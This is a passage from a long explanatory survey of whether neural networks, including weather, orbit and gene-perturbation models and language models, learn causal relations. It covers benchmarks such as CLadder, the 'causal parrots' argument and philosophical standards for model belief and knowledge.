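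The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So when all the training orbits are undisturbed, training for accuracy alone favours Kepler's approach. If the data included planets knocked off course by collisions, fitting one ellipse to a planet's whole past would often fail, and training would probably favour calculating the force instead. Neither team reports trying this.

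The network with the short memory should handle the collision described above, since the planet's new ellipse is within the range of orbits it was trained on. It should fail if someone doubled the sun's mass, because GM was 1 in every training example and the network can't detect the change from two positions. So even a network that represents the force may correctly predict the effects of some interventions and not others. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which do not establish that a network uses the information they detect. They studied a simpler problem than Vafa and colleagues did, with one planet and one time step.

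### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

Pangu-Weather is a transformer that forecasts global weather about as well as the physics-based models of government weather services. Its developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It takes the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at one time and predicts them for a later time, but nothing in its training required these predictions to obey the laws of physics.

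Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, made changes to its simulated atmosphere that no one could make to the real one. They started from the average weather for a season, x̄, and corrected each forecast so that this average would stay constant if nothing disturbed it:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here N is Pangu-Weather, x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and f is any continuing disturbance, such as extra heat. Everything that then happened was due to the disturbance. They tried four:

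| Disturbance | Response expected from physics | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Extra heating near the equator of 0.1 °C a day | Winds converge near the heating, and waves spread towards the poles | Both, with waves in the two hemispheres that kept growing for 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure high above the North Pacific in winter | Storms form and spread eastwards | Realistic storms and fronts, but much weaker storms in summer conditions |
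| Low pressure at one height, with no matching wind | Air flows towards the low, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it blows around the low | Wind of 5 m/s towards the low after one hour and 10 m/s after three, blowing nearly around it after six |
| A weak low over the subtropical Atlantic in late summer | A hurricane develops if the low is strong enough and the air is moist | Rapid growth if the low was deeper than about 5 hPa, and decay if the air was completely dry |

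Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this.

The third experiment is the most impressive. Outside the tropics, the real atmosphere almost never has an area of low pressure without the matching wind, so the network could not simply have reproduced what usually follows such a state. When Hakim and Masanam moved the low to the equator, the wind turned more slowly, as it should. The experiment with dry air is weaker evidence. Storms in the training data presumably grew less in dry air, so a network that had learned only this correlation would also have predicted decay.

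Hakim and Masanam judged the responses against earlier research and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. They acknowledge that they chose the experiments subjectively and that the agreement is mainly qualitative. They also found jumps where the forecast switched between Pangu-Weather's separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

Observations can reveal the effect of one thing on another without an experiment if they include every common cause of the two. Nobody experimented on the weather in the ERA5 data that Pangu-Weather uses, but the data describe the atmosphere at about a million points on each of 13 levels, and their order in time shows which state came first. Hidden common causes are therefore much less of a problem than in a table of patients' records.

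Pangu-Weather could still be misled by a correlation like the one between stained fingers and lung cancer. Its inputs include the air temperature near the surface but not the sea temperature. Warm air over the ocean usually goes with warm water, which feeds storms. If someone artificially warmed only the air, the network might predict a storm that only warm water would produce.

In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether another weather network, FourCastNet, could predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of the network, leaving tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above out of some versions' data. All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Versions that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin showed some skill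 in that basin, which suggests that the network could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere. Hakim and Masanam's hurricanes did not test this kind of extrapolation, because Pangu-Weather's training data included strong hurricanes.

Later dynamical tests cover several networks at once. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) includes both Pangu-Weather and FengWu, another transformer for global weather forecasting. The versions it uses both learned from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, so if they responded to a disturbance in the same way, the shared response could still be an error they both learned from the data.

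### Predicting what happens when a gene is changed

Cell biologists can intervene directly. *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* (Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a correlation between the activity levels of two proteins with the finding that targeting one protein with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, lowers the activity of another. Biologists can now perturb hundreds of genes this way and measure changes in the expression of thousands of others (how much RNA the cell makes from each). A model that correctly predicts the result of a new perturbation has answered a question at Pearl's level of doing.

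Several research groups have trained foundation models on measurements of millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn how genes depend on one another. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods.

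Their first test used cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models further on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then used them to predict gene expression for the other pairs. One baseline always predicted no change from untreated cells. Another, the additive baseline, added the effects of the two single activations. If a gene's expression is 5 on a logarithmic scale in untreated cells, 6 after activating gene A and 7 after activating gene B, the additive baseline predicts 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 after activating both.

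All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly measured error as the distance between predicted and observed expression for the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, but other measures gave the same overall result.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where activating two genes together has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The data contained 5,035 interactions out of 124,000 possible ones. No deep learning model was better at finding them than the baseline that predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models made the same prediction regardless of which genes were activated, so they mostly did not distinguish activating one gene from activating another.

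A second test concerned single genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data. Here one baseline predicted the average result of all the training perturbations, whichever gene was perturbed. Another was the linear model

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b,

where Y is the table of expression values, G describes each measured gene by a few numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, W is a small table of weights fitted to the data, and b is the average. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

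Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tried supplying G or P from other sources. Pretraining on general measurements of cells helped only slightly. The most accurate method was the linear model with P taken from a separate dataset of perturbations, so data from interventions helped far more than a large collection of other measurements. The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, but the researchers had asked the models' developers to check their code. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also found that a simple baseline did better than the leading deep learning models.

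### Disputes over how to score the models

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* had reported that GEARS, one of the models in the comparison, outperformed the alternatives, which did not include the average of the training perturbations. *Systema* later tested GEARS and two other models on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well.

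Defenders of deep learning reply that common metrics favour predictions of the average. Suppose perturbing gene A raises the expression of a third gene by 2, and perturbing gene B lowers it by 2. A baseline that always predicts the average, 0, is wrong by 2 each time. A network that predicts a rise of 5 and a fall of 5 is wrong by 3 each time, so its error is larger even though only the network gets the direction of each effect right. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that such metrics can reward models for predicting uninformative averages, and it proposes metrics that give more weight to the genes that a perturbation changes. The title of another 2025 reply, cited in *AmbiModBench* (2026), states that deep learning models outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics.

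This objection is partly right. If a biologist wants to know which genes a drug will switch on, getting the direction right matters more than a small average error. But other metrics can make deep learning models look better than they are. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so predictions that copy the untreated cell will correlate well with the observed result. Metrics based on telling perturbations apart also have problems. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used one in a public contest in 2025, and participants found they could raise their scores by exaggerating all their predicted changes.

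Over 300 teams submitted final entries to that contest, which asked them to predict the effects of reducing the activity of genes in human stem cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics, though they had improved at telling perturbations apart. The winning team had added simple statistics, such as each gene's average expression, to its network. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that it is still unclear whether foundation models are better than simple baselines.

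### Results from 2026

The newer results are better for deep learning but still mixed. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that foundation models can reproduce a cell's overall expression after a perturbation, but their predictions of the changes correlate only modestly with the real ones. On a large set of perturbations, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports correlations of 0.08 for a version of GEARS and 0.21 for the best deep learning variant it tested. A simple linear method beat them all.

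*OCCAM* (2026) describes a new network that distinguished perturbations better than every other model and simple baseline in its comparison. Across four metrics and three test settings, it came first in 5 of 12 comparisons when simple baselines were included. In one unfamiliar cell line, however, all five deep learning models had average errors of at least 0.14, while predicting the average untreated cell gave an error of 0.014. *SCALE* (2026) reports a network that beat competing methods on seven metrics. Its developers also used it to predict which immune signalling proteins would produce different responses, and experiments on blood cells from three donors confirmed the predictions. These confirmed predictions are better evidence of causal knowledge than a high score on existing data, although they cover only a few perturbations.

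Another test is to infer causes from effects. A model that accurately represents how genes affect one another should be able to identify which perturbation probably produced a cell's altered state. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark on unfamiliar cell lines in which GEARS and two other models built to predict effects did little better than chance at identifying the perturbation.

The Arc Institute made its second contest harder. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) asked teams to predict the effects of reducing the activity of genes in cell lines whose responses the models had never seen. Teams received only measurements of the unperturbed cells and a list of genes, but they could train on any other data. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, won and credited a new algorithm and its own data on perturbations in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina has a commercial interest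 in saying so, but its account fits the earlier finding that perturbation data help most. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports in its headline that the top seven teams all drew on real experiments. It gives the winning score as 0.4399, which does not by itself show how much better the winner was than a simple baseline.

### A gap of principle or of training data

Pangu-Weather shows that a network trained only to predict observations can sometimes give correct answers about interventions. This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network's success depended on records that included most of what affects the weather. Where the records omit a common cause, as with sea temperature, more records of the same kind would not help, but recording the missing variable or collecting data from interventions could.

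The orbit networks had a different problem, in that they could achieve low error on undisturbed orbits without learning about forces. The data did not rule out learning about them. Newton's laws had generated every training example, and Vafa and colleagues supplied 20 billion symbols of data. Liu and colleagues got a precise representation of the force mainly by changing the form of the inputs and shortening the network's memory.

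The data are part of the problem with genes. Experiments have covered only some genes in some kinds of cell, and the measurements are noisy. In announcing a study of models at different noise levels, the company Cellular Intelligence says that many existing techniques capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. But the deep learning models also make poor use of the data they have, since simple methods often do better with the same experiments. *The Delta Gap* estimates that averaging the results of the most similar known perturbations could reach a correlation of 0.59, if a model could identify them.

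These failures show that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular network has learned about causes. Of Liu and colleagues' two orbit networks, the one that made better predictions represented the force less precisely. None of these failures is evidence that deep learning cannot, in principle, learn about causes.

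## Whether language models reason about causes or repeat what people wrote

A network trained on measurements of cells has to infer which genes affect which from the data, whereas a language model can use what people have written about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models can answer causal questions this way without having a causal model of the world.

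### The causal parrots argument

Their main example is that altitude affects temperature. One can learn this by measuring both in many places and making suitable assumptions about the equations that relate them. One can also read it on Wikipedia. Zečević and colleagues suggest that only the first of these counts as understanding. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns from text, not from physical measurements, and nobody builds causal equations into it.
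2. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions.
3. But texts contain causal facts, such as "altitude affects temperature", and these sentences are correlated with questions on the same subject.
4. A model that has learned such correlations can answer the questions correctly without a causal model of altitude, temperature or anything else.
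5. So when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is only reciting a fact from its training text.

The third step describes what they call a "loop hole" in the theorem, because here the data themselves contain the causal assumptions. The argument also explains some of the models' errors, since texts contain false causal claims as well as true ones, and a model trained to predict text learns both.

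### Meta structural causal models

Zečević and colleagues make this idea precise by defining a meta structural causal model. A model M₂ is meta with respect to a model M₁ if we can use observations of M₂ to answer questions about interventions in M₁. The variables of M₁ are ordinary quantities, and the variables of M₂ can be causal facts about M₁.

Their example simplifies a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates per head, which probably exists because rich countries have more of both. It uses three fair coin flips for each country. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth coin and a second coin both land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth coin and a third coin both land heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of the countries with high chocolate consumption do. Someone who saw only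 these figures might recommend that countries eat more chocolate to produce more laureates.

Now let M₂ have a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of M₁. That graph has arrows from wealth to chocolate and to laureates, but none from chocolate to laureates. Anyone who observes W can conclude that making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter. Observing W is like reading a sentence in a book, yet it helps answer a question at Pearl's level of doing.

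The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The definition specifies which questions the text could answer, but not how a model arrives at its answers. The graph does not contain the figure of a quarter. Getting it requires combining the graph with the observed share of countries that have many laureates, which is a small piece of causal reasoning. A reader who found the graph in one book and the share in another, and combined them, would not be parroting either book.

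Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when its training data contained the fact and reciting it minimises the training error. They acknowledge that they can't prove this, because no one can identify the process that generated all the causal claims in the training text. They could only test how often models answered correctly, and because the models of the time often failed, the researchers called them weak parrots. But the conjecture allows for both right and wrong answers, so counting them can do little to confirm it. Right answers that appeared nowhere in the training text would be evidence against it.

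Their own experiments included six questions about chains of causes among made-up things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answered all six correctly without seeing any worked examples, while the older GPT-3 got none right. GPT-4 had probably learned from logic exercises that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But it could not have read anywhere what Quab causes, so it must at least have applied a general pattern to a new case.

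### Language models as cultural technologies

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik proposed a related view in 2023, comparing language models to writing, printing, libraries and search engines, which are cultural technologies that pass on what people have found out. They contrast this transmission with how children and scientists test their ideas against the world and revise them. For example, someone who has to draw a circle without a compass might use a round-bottomed teapot rather than a ruler, which is more closely associated with compasses but would not help. In 2025, Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense information from many people into a form that others can use.

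On the view that language models are cultural technologies, a language model is a record of human knowledge, like a library. This is less dismissive than calling it a parrot, since libraries are very useful even though they don't understand their books. But a cultural technology can do more than return what people put into it. A pocket calculator applies methods that people invented to sums that nobody has done before. Language models could therefore be cultural technologies whether they only repeat causal facts or also apply methods of causal reasoning.

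### What people learn from books

Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer read it or heard it from someone else, rather than comparing smokers with non-smokers themselves. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and people form most of their causal beliefs about medicine, history and distant places this way. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that language models resemble people in this respect, because people also recall that higher places are colder instead of looking at data. If learning from text ruled out causal knowledge, people would have very little of it.

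Suppose a woman reads in a book that smoking causes lung cancer, and a developer trains a language model on the same book. Unlike the model, she has seen cigarettes and sick people, so she can connect the words to things in the world. This helps her with some tasks, such as recognising a smoker. But learning from testimony doesn't always require having seen the things described, because she could also learn from the book that a certain gene raises the risk of cancer, although she has never seen a gene.

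A human reader can ask who wrote a book and whether a tobacco company paid for it. Next-word training rewards a model as much for predicting a cigarette advertisement as for predicting a medical textbook. But a model that predicts both well has to keep track of which kind of text it is continuing, and developers later train it to give answers that people judge to be accurate. Many human readers never check their sources, so although people and models do differ here, the difference is one of degree.

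A more important difference may be what she can do with the claim. She can work out that quitting would lower her brother's risk, although the book doesn't mention him. A child who had memorised the sentence in a language he didn't understand could not, and we would not say he had learned about smoking from it. We can apply the same standard to a language model. Pietsch's account of learning from text and the experiments on passive learning give some reason to think that text can teach a model more than separate facts, but researchers have to test whether a model has learned more than that.

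### The tests of 2023

One early test used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of measurements of 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models only the names of the variables and asked which caused which. Their best method, which used GPT-4, was right about 97 per cent of the time, better than programs that analysed the measurements. Zečević and colleagues replied that the models hadn't used the measurements and that the collection's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are correct. Since textbooks discuss many of the pairs, the test mostly measures recall of causal facts. Such recall can still be useful, and Kıcıman and colleagues proposed using language models in place of an expert's background knowledge when setting up a causal analysis.

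Recalling that altitude affects temperature is also different from having memorised the answers to a test. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports experiments in which models tried to reconstruct the causal graphs in widely used tests. The results cast doubt on whether those tests measure reasoning, and the paper calls for new ones based on recent science. Researchers checked for such memorisation in *DMCD* (2026), a system in which a language model proposes a causal graph from descriptions of the variables. They replaced the variables' names with neutral labels and reworded the descriptions, and found none. But they were testing their own system, and the reworded descriptions kept their meaning, so the model could still draw on what it had read about the subject.

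Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed the Corr2Cause benchmark so that models could not answer its questions by recall. Each question states which of up to six variables are correlated and asks what follows about their causes. For example, a question might state that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and ask whether A causes C. It does, if there are no hidden variables and no effects that cancel exactly. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) reports that the models of 2023 did no better than guessing. Further training on such questions helped, but the models failed again when the variable names or wording differed from those in training.

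Jin and colleagues also created CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph in words, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether drinking coffee will make an alarm more likely to ring. Guessing would be right half the time. Yu and Zhou (2026) report in *Caliper* that GPT-4 scored 62 per cent and Meta's LLaMa-1 scored 44 per cent. Current models that write out their reasoning regularly score above 90 per cent, but researchers disagree about whether better causal reasoning explains the improvement.

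### Replacing the names

If a model reasons from the graph and the probabilities in a question, the names of the variables shouldn't affect its answers. Yu and Zhou tested this on fourteen open-weight models by replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂. They almost always asked the models to answer without written reasoning.

When familiar names were removed from CLadder's questions about interventions, the average score of the five smaller models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent, and that of the nine larger ones from 64.2 to 57.5 per cent. The smaller models' scores fell more on familiar subjects, by 21 points for questions about vaccines and 12 points for those about smoking. This fits the idea that the models had been relying partly on what they had read about these subjects. Yu and Zhou conclude that there is little evidence of causal reasoning in such models without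 the familiar names.

But the replacement also damaged some questions. "Will drinking coffee increase the chance of ringing alarm?" became "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?", because the program treated "drinking" as the name of a variable. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause of the drop, because scores did not fall on questions about observations or on questions that already used nonsense words. But the models had scored close to 50 per cent on those questions before the replacement, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

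Yu and Zhou found much larger drops when they replaced every noun in two tests of common sense. The larger models' average on one of these, CRASS, fell from 92 to 62 per cent. This is weak evidence about reasoning because the nouns contained information needed for the answer. For example, "What would have happened if the child had touched a spoon instead of the stove?" would become "What would have happened if the X₁ had touched an X₂ instead of the X₃?", which no person could answer either.

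They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, and its score on the CLadder questions fell by only 3.2 points. Their results therefore mostly concern what models can do when they have to answer immediately.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argue that even very high scores on CLadder are poor evidence of causal reasoning. They tested several recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

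In the coffee question, the alarm rings 42 per cent of the time for people who don't drink coffee and 66 per cent for people who do. One can answer "yes" just by noticing that the second number is larger and that the question contains the word "increase". Clarke and colleagues found that this rule gives the right answer to nearly all of CLadder's questions about average effects, even when the question contains five more probabilities. They also trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions, and it was right 87 per cent of the time.

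Language models can learn these shortcuts too. Four models that had probably never trained on CLadder scored between 52 and 64 per cent on it. After training on 16,000 of its questions and answers, all four scored above 94 per cent. Copies of CLadder are now widespread online, so many newer models have probably trained on it.

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal reasoner would need:

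| What they removed | Effect on leading models |
|---|---|
| The background conditions, the causal graph or both | Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| The first probability, the second or all of them | Accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance |
| Single words or parts of words | Some answers from GPT-5.2 changed completely |

GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when "hard" was removed from "hard-working". It was right only 8 per cent of the time on another question that differed little except in the names of the variables.

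The small effect of removing the graph is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than it looks, because a sensible person who read the coffee question without its graph would probably assume that nothing unusual was going on and answer "yes". The answers that models gave without the probabilities are harder to defend, although familiar stories may have helped the models guess. A fairer test would check whether a model notices missing information. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) introduces test sets along these lines, including some with rephrased questions and some with insufficient information.

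The strongest result in Clarke and colleagues' study comes from CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions about abstract variables. All the leading models they tested scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, no better than guessing. A general ability to reason about counterfactuals should have raised those scores.

However, the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench. So CounterBench has superficial patterns of its own, and the language models weren't using the ones that the random forest had learned. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge this. It counts against the simplest version of their explanation, that language models and the random forest succeed on CLadder by using the same shortcuts. Every language model also scored oddly close to 50 per cent, and other researchers should check whether the wording of the questions or the required answer format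 contributed.

### The neuron diagram test

Vervoort and Nikolaev tested language models on 25 neuron diagrams, a tool from philosophy that David Lewis popularised. In these diagrams, circles stand for events, arrows show which events bring about others, and lines ending in a dot show which events prevent others. The researchers described each diagram in words and asked the models what caused the last event.

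In the first diagram, C brings about D, and D brings about E. A would bring about B, which would also bring about E, but C prevents B. Both C and A occur. Most people judge that C caused E and that A did not, yet E would have happened even without C, because A would have brought it about through B. Similarly, a man who kills someone by poisoning their coffee causes the death even if a second poisoner was ready to do it if he didn't. So a model can't identify the cause just by checking whether the effect would have occurred without a given event.

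GPT-3.5 gave a fully correct answer for only one diagram, and GPT-4 for 13. In February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right and 9 partly right, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 fully and 15 partly right, and o3-mini got 2 fully and 11 partly right. All these models are now old. In a smaller test of two of these models, replacing the letters with labels such as "Aness" and "Bness" made no difference, so the two models were not depending on familiar names.

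The models may still have recalled some of the answers. Many of the diagrams come from a well-known book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. In one group of nine diagrams, eight of them from the book, GPT-4 got six right. It did much worse on complicated diagrams that the book does not discuss, but these were also harder, so either recall or limited reasoning ability could explain the result. Vervoort and Nikolaev judged the answers partly by their own intuitions and by a definition of "cause" that they had developed to fit these same diagrams. They did not test people for comparison.

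Every question also described which events would bring about or prevent which others. The models had to work out what would happen given that description and match people's judgments about which events to call causes, but they did not have to discover the causal structure.

### New events and particular cases

Another way to try to rule out recall is to ask about events from after a model's training ended. CausalProbe-2024 did this with news articles. Yu and Zhou report that its creators concluded that language models were capable only of "level-1" causal reasoning, which relies on causal knowledge they already have. But new events often have familiar causes. A model trained on many reports of storms can guess why a roof came off last week, even if none of those reports mentioned that roof. The test can also become easier for later models, which may have been trained on the same articles.

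Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) review many such tests in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of causal questions about particular situations, such as whether smoking caused a certain patient's lung cancer. They divide the questions into those about causes that a text states or implies, those about what an action would lead to, and those about what would have happened if something had been different. Most research has been on the first kind.

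Studies in the survey found that GPT models often reported causal links between events that had none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may come from the training text, because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. This would fit with models learning causal claims partly from how people write about causes. Qwen models tended to make the opposite error, answering that the text did not contain enough information when it did.

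The survey also reports that language models do very well on short texts with a simple causal structure, but much worse on long texts where several causes contribute to an event to different degrees. Most of the tests draw on Wikipedia, news and common sense. Zhao and colleagues warn that a right answer may come from memory or a shortcut, and recommend checking the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

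### What a right answer can show

If a language model answers that smoking causes lung cancer, that is good evidence that it has this causal information, wherever it came from, but it doesn't show whether the model can use the information to work out anything else. Testing that requires questions whose answers depend on the causal structure and that a model couldn't answer from memory.

Pairs of questions that differ only in their causal structure would be a good test. Suppose half of a group of animals have an invented trait called zim. Another invented trait, blick, is present in 20 per cent of the animals with zim and 80 per cent of those without it. A third trait, fep, is distributed like this:

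| | Share with fep, if they have zim | Share with fep, if they lack zim |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with blick | 90% | 80% |
| Animals without blick | 30% | 20% |

In both questions, zim and blick each affect fep, and there are no hidden common causes. Both are about whether giving zim to every animal would make fep more common than giving it to none. Blick also affects zim in the first question, whereas zim affects blick in the second.

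If blick affects zim, giving zim to an animal doesn't change whether it has blick, so half of the animals have blick either way. Fep would occur in 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 per cent of the animals if all had zim and in 50 per cent if none did, so the answer is yes. If zim affects blick, giving every animal zim would leave only 20 per cent with blick. Fep would then occur in 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 per cent, against 68 per cent if none had zim, so the answer is no.

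The names and numbers are the same in both questions, so a model couldn't get both right by relying on familiar words or comparing two probabilities. Without the sentence about blick and zim, the question couldn't be answered. A model that did well on many such pairs, with different names, numbers and wording, would very probably be using the causal structure described in the questions.

The model might have learned the method from a statistics textbook, but so do students, and a student who applies it to new data isn't repeating the textbook's answers. The causal parrots argument is weakest here, because text contains methods of reasoning as well as facts. Failing the test would not show that a model has no causal information, since many people who know that smoking causes lung cancer would get at least one of the two questions wrong.

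Even a perfect score would leave open whether the model could find out for itself which way the arrow between zim and blick runs.

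## Whether a model's causal information counts as knowledge

If a language model correctly answers every question about smoking and lung cancer, including whether quitting or scrubbing stained fingers lowers a smoker's risk, it carries correct causal information. A medical encyclopedia does too, but people don't usually say that an encyclopedia knows anything. On the textbook analysis of knowledge, the model would also have to believe that smoking causes lung cancer and be justified in believing it. Other accounts require something else, such as a certain structure inside the model or skill at a task.

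### Whether a model can believe that smoking causes lung cancer

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it is trained only to predict the next word, because keeping track of which sentences are true could help it predict text. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who left many descendants, and people came to have true beliefs about many things in the process. In their view, critics who hold that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word confuse the goal of a system's training with the way the system reaches it.

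One way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if smoking causes lung cancer than a dollar if it doesn't probably believe that it does. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside it, which no one can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to work out its output. They set four standards for calling such a state a belief, which come out as follows for the claim about smoking:

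- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about which sentences are true, on subjects where the model's training should have made it right. The claim about smoking is a good test because it is settled.
- Coherence: the state marks "smoking does not cause lung cancer" as false and "lung cancer is an effect of smoking" as true. It also works for combinations, such as "smoking causes lung cancer and Paris is in France".
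- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way for claims about causes as for claims about cities or numbers.
- Use: the model's output depends on the state in the way that a person's actions depend on beliefs.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets the standards, the more helpful it is to speak of belief.

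Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs. They also considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable. A model that had read only tobacco advertisements, for example, might reasonably conclude that smoking is harmless. But it is hard to say what a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and true beliefs explain its successes better. Their standard still allows for some false beliefs. If a state is accurate about cities, numbers and plants, researchers can use it to discover that the model has a false belief about smoking.

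No single standard is enough. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones very accurately, but none of their sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Coherence alone is too weak a standard because other properties of sentences are just as coherent as truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that probes for truth probably detect an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept, since models learn by imitating human text. The claim about smoking can't show which of these a probe detects because it is both true and widely accepted. "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" would be a better test because many people believe it but studies have not supported it.

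The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a single direction fitted to statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. In 15 models, a random true statement had a 94 to 100 per cent chance of scoring higher on this direction than a random false one. But at a threshold that only 1 per cent of false statements passed, typically only half of the true ones passed. These findings also concern cities and translations, so they may not hold for statements about causes.

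To test whether a model uses the information it represents, Marks and Tegmark asked one whether a statement was true and shifted its internal state from "true" to "false", which strongly affected its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a more demanding test. They suggest asking a model what to take outside in the rain, then shifting its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the belief. The same test would work for smoking, by checking whether the altered model still advises a smoker to quit.

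A model might represent "smoking causes lung cancer" as true, handle every negation and rewording correctly, and still not use this representation when someone asks about quitting. It would then accept the sentence without having the causal belief it expresses. Models can also hold beliefs more or less firmly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, which found that further training can implant beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, but that implanted beliefs remained brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

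The hospital's network does not meet these standards. It processes patients' records but never the sentence "smoking causes lung cancer", so it has no state that marks this sentence as true or false.

### Reliability, reasons and luck

If a model believes that smoking causes lung cancer, process reliabilists will ask how often the process that produced the belief yields true beliefs, and internalists will ask what reasons the model has for it. A model could meet either standard and still be right by luck.

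Imagine a model that says a habit causes a disease whenever the habit is common among people with that disease. Its developers test it on 100 questions from a medical textbook, most of them about real causes, and it gets 90 right. It also correctly says that smoking causes lung cancer. But heavy drinking, carrying a lighter, owning an ashtray and chewing nicotine gum are also common among people with lung cancer, so the model wrongly says that these four habits cause it too.

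The model's rule is reliable as a way of answering textbook questions about health, but not as a way of answering questions about the habits of lung cancer patients. Reliabilism doesn't specify how broadly to describe a process, which philosophers call the generality problem. A counterfactual test is more revealing. If smoking had been harmless but still common among lung cancer patients, as Fisher suspected, the model would have given the same answer, that smoking causes the disease, so it is right about smoking only by luck.

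Having reasons doesn't rule out luck either. Suppose a scientist invents the data for a study and concludes that smoking causes lung cancer. A doctor and a language model have read this study and nothing else on the subject. Most published medical studies use real data, so both acquired the belief in a fairly reliable way, and both can cite the study as their reason. Yet neither seems to know that smoking causes lung cancer.

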